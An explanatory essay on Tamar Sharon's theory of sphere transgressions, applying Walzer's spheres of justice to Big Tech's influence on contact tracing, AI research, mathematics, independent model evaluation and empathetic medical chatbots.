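# Tamar Sharon's theory of sphere transgressions, applied to AI research and AI governance

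## How Sharon extends Walzer's theory of justice to technology firms

A sphere transgression occurs when someone converts an advantage gained in one area of social life into power in another. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer developed the underlying idea in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), mainly with money and political office in mind. Since 2020 the philosopher Tamar Sharon and her colleagues have applied it to Big Tech, by which they mean Alphabet (Google's parent company), Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as firms such as Palantir and Huawei. They argue that these firms won their lead in digital technology more or less fairly, but that this lead now gives them unfair influence over medicine, schooling and government.

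Sharon is a professor of philosophy at Radboud University in the Netherlands and co-director of iHub, its centre for research on digitalisation and society. According to her university staff page, *Prof. T. Sharon (Tamar)*, she also sits on the European Group on Ethics, which advises the President of the European Commission on science and new technologies.

### Walzer's spheres

Walzer wrote partly in answer to John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) offered two principles for distributing everything people want from society, including liberties, opportunities, income and offices. Walzer thought no such short list of principles could cover all these goods. His argument, which Knoll (2019) reconstructs in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, begins with what goods mean to the people who share them out. Members of a society have some common understanding of what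 medical care is for, and Walzer held that it follows from this understanding that care should go to the people who need it. Public honours mean something else and should go to those who deserve them. Money changes hands by free exchange. Political power in a democracy goes to whoever can persuade fellow citizens, each of whom has a vote. Each such good, together with the rule that fits it (its distributive principle), makes up a sphere.

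Walzer accepted that people end up with very different amounts of most things under these rules. He opposed "simple equality", in which everyone holds the same amount of some good, because he expected it to break down quickly and the state to have to restore it repeatedly. He objected to dominance, where having one good is enough to get many others. Money is the main example in present-day societies. If it buys better medical treatment, better schooling and access to politicians, then inequality in the market creates inequality in those areas too. Walzer's general principle is that nobody should receive a good *x* merely because they possess some other good *y*, with no regard to what *x* means.

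Walzer called the resulting ideal complex equality. If voters choose citizen X over citizen Y for political office, the two become unequal in politics, but they remain equals overall as long as the office doesn't also bring X better medical care, better schooling for X's children or business opportunities. He used the word tyranny for cases where one advantage is converted into others in this way, because people who control a dominant good end up controlling other people. Part of his remedy was to block certain exchanges, and he listed things that money should not be able to buy.

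Walzer considered the spheres only relatively autonomous, since what happens in one affects the others. Knoll criticizes him for relying on political power to guard the boundaries between spheres without explaining how to stop officeholders from crossing them. Sharon's cases show a different form of this problem, because officeholders often invite technology firms into other spheres.

### A sphere for digital goods

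*Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024) adds a sphere to Walzer's theory for digital products and expertise, from hardware and cloud infrastructure to data analysis. The sphere's distributive principle is a form of merit. On this view, Apple's or Google's lead is not unjust as long as the companies earned it by making things that work well.

The problem starts when other sectors want technology firms' digital expertise. Hospitals and schools that are short of staff look for digital remedies, as do policymakers who hope to shrink farming's ecological footprint. This expertise then becomes a dominant good in Walzer's sense, and the firms that hold most of it gain entry to one sector after another. Stevens and colleagues give this demand as much weight as the firms' own ambitions. Officials and professionals seek out technology companies, often because they believe the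 public sector is bad at building digital tools itself.

The three authors give two reasons why a technology firm's entry into a new sphere can be unfair even when it is invited. The firm does not necessarily have the medical, legal or teaching expertise that ought to guide decisions there, and it does not answer to the public as a public body does. They also worry that the technology itself tends to bring with it a preference for efficiency, standardisation and control. When patient records went digital, medical staff had to collect and process different kinds of data, which changed their work whether or not anybody sold the data. In education, Google now goes beyond supplying software by training teachers to use its products and awarding "Reference School" certificates for outstanding use of them.

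Sharon laid the basis for this in an earlier paper, *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (2021), where she examined how people justified technology firms' partnerships in health care. She found that they seldom appealed to market values, although critics usually described the partnerships as the market invading medicine. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, talked about democratising medical data. The chief medical officer of Verily, Alphabet's life-sciences company, talked about helping clinicians cope with ever larger datasets, and university researchers who worked with the firms gave similar reasons. Sharon's evidence is a selection of interviews, company statements and a study protocol. It shows that people on both sides of the partnerships appeal to non-market values, but not how often they do so.

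Sharon neither took these statements at face value nor dismissed them as salesmanship. She drew on the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who describe several "orders of worth", shared vocabularies that people use to defend what they do as serving the common good. The "civic" order is based on equality and participation, and the "industrial" order on efficiency and technical competence. Boltanski and Thévenot do not rank these orders, so Sharon turned to Walzer to judge when importing one into another sphere does damage. She accepted that some imports are beneficial, but she feared the import of technical expertise most, because it makes the firms hard to avoid in every sector that digitalises.

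Other philosophers had applied Walzer's theory to information technology before Sharon. For instance, van den Hoven, Helbing and colleagues (2012), in *FuturICT*, applied his spheres to personal data. Many people are content for doctors to use their medical records to cure disease, but would object if a bank used the same records to refuse them a mortgage. On this view, the wrong is that data moves from a sphere where it is relevant to one where it is not. Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity" similarly holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Stevens and colleagues track companies instead of data. This matters in practice because a firm can gain power over a sphere without moving any personal data out of it.

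### The contact-tracing interface of 2020

That is roughly what happened in April 2020, when Apple and Google announced a joint system for tracing contacts of people with COVID-19. The system was an API (application programming interface), a set of functions in the phone's software that health authorities could use to build their own apps. Sharon made it her first full case study of sphere transgression in *Blind-sided by privacy* (2020).

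The design was careful about privacy. Each phone broadcast a random number over Bluetooth, changed it every 10 to 20 minutes, and stored the numbers it picked up from nearby phones. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, other phones checked their stored numbers for a match and warned their owners if they found one. The system needed no location data or central database. It closely resembled DP-3T, a protocol that European academics had designed to prioritize privacy, and both the DP-3T researchers and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed it. Critics included the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, who warned that building the function into the operating system created a dormant capacity for mass surveillance. Sharon's argument does not depend on whether he was right, because she supposes that the companies got privacy exactly right and asks what else was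 at stake.

Part of Sharon's answer concerns health. Human contact tracers find out where two people met, what they were doing and for how long, then work out which meetings could have spread the virus. A Bluetooth signal can travel up to 30 metres and pass through a wall, and it carries no information about ventilation. Tracers also win people's trust and check that those in quarantine have food. Some public health officials wanted a central database so that they could screen out false alarms before people began to ignore the warnings. In the public argument, though, "centralised" had come to mean "government spying", and the epidemiological case got little attention.

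French officials were already working on a centralised app and asked Apple and Google for a way to make it run. The companies said they would support only decentralised designs. A Latvian representative, whose government did adopt the companies' interface, described running into a brick wall built in Silicon Valley. According to a blog post at the London School of Economics, the companies had this leverage because they restrict how apps may use Bluetooth on their phones, and outside developers cannot get round the restriction. Germany gave up its centralised system, and Britain dropped its own in June 2020. Sharon concludes that two companies had set the terms on which elected governments could pursue a public health policy. The outcome is not in doubt, but her evidence for the negotiations is press reports and officials' own accounts, so it comes mainly from the governments' side.

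It is less clear whether the outcome was bad. A writer for SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, thought Apple's refusal to bend its rules had benefited UK citizens, because their government would otherwise have rolled out a less private app. The law professors Bambauer and Ray complained that a design which put privacy above everything rarely gave users any information. Sharon does not need to settle this dispute, because her objection is that the companies weighed privacy against useful warnings when that decision belonged to health authorities and elected governments.

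Judged on privacy alone, the interface does well, and many experts rated it highly. Sharon suggests that good privacy can even help a firm enter a new sphere, because it satisfies critics who would otherwise object. Market power explains more. Apple and Google control the world's main mobile operating systems, which is why France could not get its way, and no theory of spheres is needed to see this. But market power does not explain why the tracers' knowledge was lost. A Bluetooth app built entirely by a public agency would have lost most of the same knowledge, so the loss results from digitalising the work. Breaking up Apple or Google would not prevent it, and the companies are not solely to blame for it.

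Firms sometimes filled gaps left by shrinking public services rather than pushing their way in, a point Sharon makes about Britain and the United States. A case study of the British contact-tracing app by Chatham House, the London policy institute, similarly connected the app's history with a decade of budget cuts and the centralisation of public health services, as well as with consolidation in the mobile systems market. Sharon does not ask for spheres to be completely separate, since contact tracing needs technical as well as epidemiological skill. She proposes that law, professional practice and oversight should set conditions for a firm's entry.

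### Sphere Transgression Watch

Sharon's team launched an online database, Sphere Transgression Watch, in April 2022 to show how far the pattern extends. It collects examples of technology companies' activities outside their original business, sorts them by sphere (health, education, news, urban planning and others) and shows how these activities have grown over time. Outside researchers can add entries. The launch notice, Radboud University's *New digital tool reveals spheres of influence of big tech companies*, lists nine companies: Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, Palantir, IBM, Meta, Alphabet and the genetic-testing firm 23andMe.

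The original list did not include OpenAI or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. Neither iHub's project page, *Sphere Transgression Watch*, nor the tool's own *About us* page mentions later additions, so it is unclear whether the database covers OpenAI today. AI work by Alphabet or Microsoft is within its scope, since both companies were on the original list.

The entries are examples that researchers have chosen to submit, so a tall column for health may partly reflect a team that studies health. They are also not a list of proven wrongs, since the team says on its home page that transgressions may be beneficial. Walzer regarded transgressions as unjust by definition, so Sharon seems to use the word more loosely than he did. At a 2022 event that the University of Amsterdam (2022) summarised, she called spheres a somewhat heuristic concept and a transgression a "red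 flag" that calls for closer investigation. Yet two years later she and her co-authors described the power gained in this way as illegitimate. The group moves between treating a transgression as a reason to investigate and treating it as a wrong, and the first position is much easier to defend.

### Objections to separate spheres

Stevens and colleagues raise the objection that there may be no separate digital sphere. Software now runs through hospitals, courts and schools, so the digital may instead be a layer across every sphere, more like electricity than like medicine. They reply that the separate sphere is a heuristic that helps reveal risks other approaches hide, and they leave open whether such a sphere exists. Critics doubted the foundations of Walzer's theory long before anyone applied it to technology. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, judged his autonomous spheres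 too weak to support much theory.

Much of Sharon's theory survives even if the objection succeeds. Walzer's principle forbids distributing *x* to people merely because they hold *y*, and digital expertise can be the *y* without having a sphere of its own. But it becomes harder to describe technology firms as outsiders crossing a border, because a hospital's software supplier is then already inside the health sphere. Influence also runs in the other direction. In the special issue that the 2024 editorial introduces, the legal scholar Pietro Ortolani describes a "counter-transgression", in which legal expertise and values enter technology companies through bodies such as Facebook's Oversight Board.

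The claim that the firms earned their lead can also be disputed, and the authors concede many of the objections in a footnote. They list manipulative and unlawful treatment of customers, business models subsidised until rivals gave up, and the purchase of smaller competitors. They reply that the success of these firms "can be seen – and is seen by many – as primarily merit-based". This is a weak defence of the firms. It is stronger within Walzer's theory, where shared understandings determine what counts as fair, but even there, many people share the opposite view. Sharon also cites evidence against it in her own 2020 paper, which refers to the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that governments took the early risks behind the internet and the iPhone. The authors also do not explain why merit, rather than free exchange, should govern goods that companies mostly sell.

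Sharon's objection holds even if Google gained its position unfairly. Using that position to shape schooling is still a conversion of one advantage into another, and the unfair gain is an additional, earlier wrong. The theory would, however, lose its contrast between a fair advantage in Google's own sphere and an unfair one in another.

The oldest objection came from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who reviewed Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983 and denied that Americans share the understandings on which the theory rests. Walzer thought that public programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid showed that Americans see medical care as a good that should go to those who need it. Dworkin pointed out that the rich buy far better care than the poor receive, and asked why this should not count as part of what medicine means in America. If people disagree about what a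 good means, no shared meaning can settle how to distribute it justly. Dworkin also suspected Walzer of tacitly assuming a fixed set of spheres, each of which a society must accept whole or not at all.

Walzer replied to Dworkin that July in The New York Review of Books. He denied that the spheres were fixed, saying that their boundaries move and that one has to study a particular society to discover them. He also distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People from radically different cultures may have no common understanding of a good, and then they have to reach an accommodation through politics. People within one culture more often disagree about how to interpret something they share. Both sides of the affirmative action debate, for example, accept that jobs have something to do with talent. Walzer wrote that arguments over interpretation can go better or worse, much as Dworkin's ideal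 judge finds the right decision in a hard case by drawing out principles already in the law.

Dworkin objected that Walzer had no way to show that "medicine is for those in need" is a better reading of American practice than "medicine is for sale, with exceptions". In Dworkin's own theory, when two readings fit the record equally well, a judge picks the one that comes closer to justice in the abstract, but Walzer had rejected that standard.

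Sharon inherits the difficulty, and in her field the disagreement is often between members of the same profession. Her 2021 paper describes medical researchers who welcome the firms' analytical skills as good for medicine. She deals with such disputes more openly than Walzer did, because she starts from the reasons people give and expects to find several ideas of the common good in a single hospital. But when one doctor praises Verily's analytics and another calls them an intrusion, she still needs grounds for siding with one of them. Appealing to what medicine means will not settle the dispute, because the doctors disagree about that meaning.

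## Industry's hold on AI research and academic science

Stevens and colleagues list science among the sectors that Big Tech has entered. Their only supporting reference is to a programme on fairness in AI that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran jointly with Amazon. In its call for proposals, NSF (2021) expected to spend $7.6 million on 10 to 12 projects. Amazon supplied part of the money but had no say in which proposals won, and its employees could join a project only if their main job was elsewhere, such as at a university. NSF and Amazon each intended to give about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021).

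This partnership is weak evidence of a transgression. Amazon contributed money, which Walzer already had in mind as the dominant good, and NSF kept control of project selection. If Amazon had any influence, it came earlier, when the partners chose the subject. NSF hoped the projects would lead to broader acceptance of AI systems, which suits a company that sells them. But it also invited proofs that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, which are of little use to such a company.

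Sharon's group knows medical research much better than AI research. In 2015 Apple launched ResearchKit, a software framework for building iPhone apps that collect data for medical studies. For *Sphere transgressions in medical research* (2024), Marthe Stevens interviewed researchers in the Netherlands and the United States who used it. These researchers "made do" with ResearchKit rather than simply welcoming or resisting it. Stevens took the phrase from the French theorist Michel de Certeau, who used it for the tactics by which people turn a system they don't control to their own purposes.

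Stevens meant this partly as a correction to her own group's theory, which she thought could make Big Tech's arrival look like a one-way colonisation of passive researchers. Her interviews show that a company does not gain control over research just by supplying a tool. Still, researchers who make do are working around Apple's choices. For instance, a study that runs only on iPhones leaves out patients who don't own one, however the researchers use the software.

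*Digital Good*, the Radboud University group's summary of its work on health, lists three risks that privacy and competition law tend to miss: poor returns to the public on the data it supplies, the gradual reshaping of a sector around technology firms' interests, and new dependencies on those firms. All three could arise in AI research. But Sharon does not appear to have published on AI research as a field, so applying her theory to it goes beyond her own claims.

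### Universities' dependence on company software

In 2025, Sharon and two Radboud colleagues, Jaap-Henk Hoepman and Bart Jacobs, initiated the *Open letter to the Executive Board of the Radboud University*, which 632 people signed. The signatories asked the board to aim for independence from Big Tech within three years. They pointed out that the university relied on Microsoft for email, documents, video calls and data storage, and that the US government could force Microsoft to cut the service off. They also argued that digital services shape how people do research, so a university with no influence over them may lose the power to decide this for itself. As an example, they accused Microsoft of pushing its AI assistant, Copilot, in Word before the university had decided how it wanted to use generative AI.

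Albert Meijer and José van Dijck adapted the letter for Utrecht University. Their *Open letter to the Executive University Board* went further by arguing that cloud companies nudge research agendas and outcomes towards work that runs on the companies' own systems, so publicly funded research can end up entrenching those companies. They gave no evidence of this nudging, but one could look for it by comparing what research groups worked on before and after their university moved to a company's cloud.

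The dependence is undisputed. Radboud University replied that it shared the concerns and was preparing a strategy in which digital sovereignty would play a key role. Cursor's *Universities and government join forces on digital autonomy* reported that Dutch universities and the responsible state secretary have also agreed in a letter of intent to work on the problem together, though van Dijck warned that independence would be more expensive and less convenient. Universities are meanwhile adding the companies' AI tools to the cloud services they already rent, which AlgoSoc's *When Big Tech rules universities* (2026) treats as a threat to academic freedom. The case fits Sharon's observation that institutions often invite the firms in. A supplier's power to stop a university's work overnight is well established here, but that power does not necessarily let it influence what researchers find,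 and the evidence for such influence is weaker.

### What the measurements show

The evidence on AI research comes from people who were not testing Sharon's theory. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* that industry increasingly dominated computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* calls these the three key ingredients of modern AI research. The share of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020, and the number of professors moving to industry grew eightfold from 2006. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025), a review openly critical of Big Tech, repeats both figures.

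*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that academic-only teams were producing a smaller share of the research that needs the most compute (the processing power used to train and run models). This was especially true of work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems. Consistent with this, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and more than 90% in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index as relayed by the newsletter *The Antibiotic Warning*. Counting models measures compute only indirectly, and the result depends on which models the compilers consider notable.

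In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their acknowledged funders, focusing on 2018 to 2022. Companies funded 4,801 of the papers, public or non-profit bodies funded 25,190, and the rest had no acknowledged funder. Over a longer period, the industry-funded share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

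Counts based on authors' employers give much higher numbers. Birhane and colleagues, cited by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, found that the share of highly cited papers with Big Tech authors at two major conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. Part of the difference is that Gnewuch and Ruas would count a paper by Google's own staff as unfunded if it lists no funder. They also had no usable data for NeurIPS. Despite their paper's title, they counted any corporate funder as industry, not only Big Tech.

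Industry-funded papers are cited more, with a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with no named funder. Gnewuch and Ruas emphasize another comparison, in which 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% in the other groups. Those percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h5-index of 570 if 570 of its papers from the past five years have at least 570 citations each. Because this index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, the division favors the smallest group, which here is industry.

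The medians are safer, but they don't show that company money causes citations, because firms may fund people who were already well known. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and take it to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

The other two findings are also modest and do not show that company research is closed off from other work. Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, but papers with other funding and unfunded papers each favoured their own group more strongly. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, which was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding and 5.03 for unfunded papers.

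### From computing power to influence

The firms' advantage consists of several goods, which they acquired in different ways. Expertise fits Sharon's digital sphere, where she thinks merit is the fair rule. Compute, however, is largely bought. An academic group with equal talent but no money cannot train a frontier model, so the dominant good in AI research looks a lot like money. Walzer's original theory can cover that without a digital sphere.

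It is also unclear whether AI companies have crossed any boundary by doing AI research. A technology firm that enters medicine may lack medical knowledge, but a firm that builds AI models already has expertise in the field's subject. When its scientists publish a better method and others adopt it, they earn their standing by the field's own rules. This would be a transgression only if the firms' resources got them something that good research alone would not, such as control over which questions other people research.

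Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues argue that companies have steered the field towards ever larger, general-purpose systems because these give an advantage to whoever has the most data and compute. Companies clearly have an interest in scale, but academics may also have followed them because scale worked. The citation data are inconclusive. Industry-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% and 72% for the other groups, and the top four fields were the same for all. That could mean that companies have little influence on what people study, or that they influence everyone, including researchers who take none of their money.

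Influence over methods is easier to see, and much of it has helped. Meta created PyTorch, a free software library that AI researchers in universities and companies use to build models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics increasingly use open, pre-trained models from industry, which spares them the cost of training their own. Companies have also supported other sciences. Sharon notes that IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft contributed computing power to COVID-19 research, and that Google set aside $20 million in cloud credits for academics. She worries that firms which provide such help can become "necessary passage points" for a whole sector. They are already close to that for a PhD student who can afford to study only the models that companies release.

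Careers are a more doubtful case of sphere transgression. A graduate who takes a better-paid job at Google has made a free choice, and nobody has used money to buy a university post. But universities lose teachers, and the public loses researchers whose employer has no product to protect. Companies are also well represented in the bodies that run the field. Seven of the 12 board members of NeurIPS in 2025 had corporate affiliations, as did the treasurer and the secretary. Companies sponsor the conference too. Walzer would object if sponsorship helped board members get their seats, but not if they owe them to their scientific reputations, and the affiliations alone cannot show which is true.

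More recently, the companies have been withdrawing from open science. By October 2025, Meta had announced drastic cuts to FAIR, its fundamental research unit, and DeepMind had stopped publishing the technical details of its leading work, according to Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025). Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the post-2020 dip in industry-funded conference papers may be part of this trend, since companies can now release technical reports on their own websites and still get plenty of attention. Critics worried about industry's earlier growth, but its withdrawal worries them too, because a company that publishes at conferences at least submits its work to the judgement of other scientists.

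### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics is a harder test for the theory because mathematicians have an unusually clear standard of their own, which is that a proof must be correct. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Later that month it published a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

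OpenAI earned recognition for a correct proof, not merely for owning many computers, so by Walzer's principle there was no transgression. Failing to credit predecessors was wrong, but human mathematicians can do this too, and the committee applied the rule that mathematicians already have against it.

The case for a transgression is stronger when a company influences which problems get solved. Panels of scientists commonly award time on large telescopes based on the merit of astronomers' proposals, but a company can allot time on its unreleased models however it likes. If those models become the main way to settle important conjectures, the company will help decide which ones get settled, even if every resulting proof is correct and properly credited.

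Jobs are another concern. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before October 6, so OpenAI's mass release cannot explain their pessimism, and the survey measured expectations rather than lost posts. Even if departments do hire fewer mathematicians, the reason may be that machines prove theorems cheaply, and a model owned by a consortium of universities could have the same effect.

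Theoretical computer scientists have already changed some of their own rules. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited authors to five submissions and required a video of an author explaining each one. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with roughly 800 for earlier editions.

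The committee was protecting human understanding of proofs, which correctness alone doesn't guarantee. As with the contact tracers' knowledge, automating the work causes the loss, regardless of who owns the software. Mathematics is therefore stronger evidence for Sharon's claim that digital tools can change a profession's values than for her claim that technology firms hold illegitimate power.

### Outside evaluators

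The firms have more direct power over research on their own models. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and they need a company's permission to test models it has not released. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

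In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Here the conversion that Sharon describes is visible without statistics. Owning a model is unremarkable in the market, but it also lets a company decide who may examine the model closely and on what terms. This is a "red flag" in Sharon's sense, though it does not show that either company has suppressed a finding. Evaluators with this much access can also learn things that no outsider could discover from the public product. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but METR's staff are there with the company's permission, while bank examiners have a legal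 right to inspect a bank.

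## AI in healthcare and other public services

Sharon's theory identifies two harms that can occur when a public service adopts AI. The service may lose autonomy, meaning its ability to govern itself without depending on outside firms. It may also lose integrity, meaning its faithfulness to its own values, such as continuity of care in medicine. A hospital that cannot leave its software supplier has lost some autonomy, however good the software is. If its staff come to value consultations mainly for their speed, the hospital has lost some integrity, even if it wrote the software itself. Stevens and colleagues trace these threats to both commerce and digitalisation, which they say tend to work together today.

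### The empathetic chatbot

Medical chatbots are a good test of the distinction because their supporters credit them with empathy, which medicine already values. Sharon wrote about them in *Technosolutionism and the empathetic medical chatbot* (2025), in *AI & Society*. Technosolutionism means treating a social problem as one that technology can fix, and so redefining the problem to suit the technology. Patients want someone to listen to them and explain things, but clinicians are short of time. The term suggests that once software can write warm replies, people may start to describe this problem as a lack of warm replies, which is much easier to fix than a lack of doctors and nurses.

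The shortage shows in doctors' inboxes. UC Riverside's *Dr. ChatGPT* (2025) describes clinicians answering routine online questions, such as those about scheduling, on top of complicated medical ones. Health providers tried limiting notifications, charging for replies and dividing the messages among general staff. These measures made doctors harder to reach, which discouraged some patients from seeking care at all.

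Chatbots have since moved into this gap. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, cites a company figure that more than 117,000 patients have used Wysa, a "digital therapist", across 31 of the talking-therapy services run by Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It also cites a report that 20% of British general practitioners use generative AI for tasks such as drafting letters to patients. As recently as 2019, a review for the British government had called empathy and compassion essential human skills that AI could not replicate.

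### What the empathy studies measured

Much of the change in opinion goes back to a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on Reddit. Health professionals from fields such as paediatrics and oncology then scored both sets of answers without being told who had written them. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 assessments, three per question, according to The News International's *Research claims ChatGPT more empathetic than actual medics*.

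IFLScience's *ChatGPT appears more empathetic than human doctors when responding to patients* reported that the raters judged about 80% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good in quality, compared with 22% of the doctors'. They gave 45% of the chatbot's answers high marks for empathy. TechTarget reported that chatbots were almost ten times more empathetic than clinicians, but that ratio compares how often each got a high mark, not how much empathy each showed.

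The doctors' answers had a median length of 52 words and the chatbot's 211. Quartz attributes the chatbot's advantage to this difference. The study cannot confirm that because it did not hold length constant, but Ayers and colleagues also gave the chatbot's "gift of time" as a main reason for its scores. *AI Better Than Humans At Healthcare Questions* adds that some of the study's authors were also raters, and that a doctor in a real conversation could have asked follow-up questions. The patients who had asked the questions did not rate the answers. The physician Robert Shmerling pointed out in *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* that the study was not designed to establish whether the answers were accurate.

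Later work has answered some of these doubts. In a study by Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), people with cancer also found the chatbot's replies more empathetic than physicians'. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample and got the same result. The researchers also coded the replies and found that the chatbot offered more validation, encouragement to follow up, praise for seeking help and medical information. It was also less directive and seemed less hurried. The chatbot was therefore doing more than making its answers longer, though most of these things are also easier to do with more time.

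The same researchers told participants who had written each reply, but sometimes gave the wrong author. Participants gave higher empathy scores to replies they believed came from a physician, regardless of who wrote them. Chatbot replies that participants attributed to a physician scored highest. Shmerling notes that some medical systems already have AI draft replies for a doctor to review, and a clinic that cared only about its empathy scores would have a reason not to tell patients that AI had drafted the reply.

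AusDoc's *We've built a system where AI provides the empathy* reports that the 2025 systematic review covered 15 studies and found AI more empathic in 13 of them. But the studies compared written replies, not meetings in person, and some may also favour the chatbot by comparing it with doctors' posts on Reddit. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* made the same comparison with two models from 2025, and its assessors rated the physicians' posts worse in every area except the use of references. GPT-5 also got significantly more negative ratings for empathy than Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a hospital buys a chatbot, the developer has therefore already largely determined its bedside manner.

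In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at answering real requests for advice about medicines. However, the three evaluators recognised the chatbot's replies almost every time, and one missed only one reply out of 70. If people give lower ratings to replies they believe a machine wrote, that may explain some of the doctors' lead. Advice about drugs also depends heavily on accuracy, which a warm tone does not improve.

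Together, the studies provide strong evidence that people like the way chatbots write to patients, but little evidence about care that lasts longer than one exchange. Quartz points out that the chatbot in the 2023 study never had to build trust over weeks or tell patients something they did not want to hear.

### What happens to care

Whether a chatbot's replies count as empathy depends on the definition. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, maintains that chatbots are not empathetic at all. Its main argument concerns the philosopher Hegel's idea of recognition, in which two people each acknowledge the other as a person. On this view, a chatbot's reply lacks recognition however well it is worded. The article treats recognition as a precondition for honesty and respect for autonomy in medicine, and holds that patients are entitled to expect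 it from whoever treats them.

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that this sets a higher standard for empathy than medicine usually does. Health researchers tend to define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and AI can plausibly do both. This is a problem for a simple technosolutionist story in which chatbots narrow the meaning of empathy, because medicine's working definition was already fairly thin. Jeremy Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, blames clinicians' working conditions and says that health systems have turned doctors into robots. If he is right, chatbots do well partly because the care they compete with was already impoverished.

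Chatbots could still entrench the thin definition. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) warns that if patients find simulated empathy more satisfying, people may come to see empathy as a technical performance, and both patients and professionals may value human presence less. *Cared for But Not Cared About?* makes a similar argument about nursing. What it calls "engineered care" supplies the feeling of comfort but removes the demands that a relationship makes on both sides. The rating studies cannot test these predictions about how values will change, because participants score replies by standards they already hold.

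*I put a lot of emotion in my work, I use it* (June 2026), an ethnography of a care company that made efficiency a guiding value, comes closer. It found that the company condensed empathy into time-limited sessions, moved it from nurses to newly created "coaches", and shifted it into exchanges through technology. A loss of integrity would look like this in practice, with people still speaking of empathy but organising it differently and giving the job to someone else. However, the study covers a single company, and its authors stress that the changes were ambiguous. It also cannot separate the effect of the technology from that of running care as a business.

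The case for chatbots is strong where patients would otherwise get nothing. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, argues that AI can express empathy without some of the biases that affect people, and that this could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls. Even a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute that denies that "caring" chatbots deliver care accepts that accurate, personal information in the middle of the night may be a great benefit. *I Really Feel Heard by AI*, an ethnographic study in China and Britain, calls chatbots "care-patches" that people use because listening has become scarce.

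One worry is that a medical chatbot introduced as a stopgap will become permanent. At a panel reported in the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026), the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain compared medical chatbots to antibiotics, which help at the time but do harm if a society relies on them too much. He feared chatbots would become a "crutch" that excuses everyone from providing human contact. A health service could show whether this is happening by reporting how it uses the time chatbots save. If clinicians spend that time with patients, chatbots may bring medical practice closer to medicine's own values. If managers use it to cut posts, patients lose human contact, even if satisfaction scores rise.

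Averages can also hide who benefits from AI assistants. Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2025) point out in *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine* that people with weak digital or reading skills are less able to use them. They therefore urge regulators to look at effects on whole populations as well as on individual patients. Medical care is meant to be distributed according to need, so a service that works best for confident writers departs from that principle even when every reply is excellent.

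### Public and open-source systems

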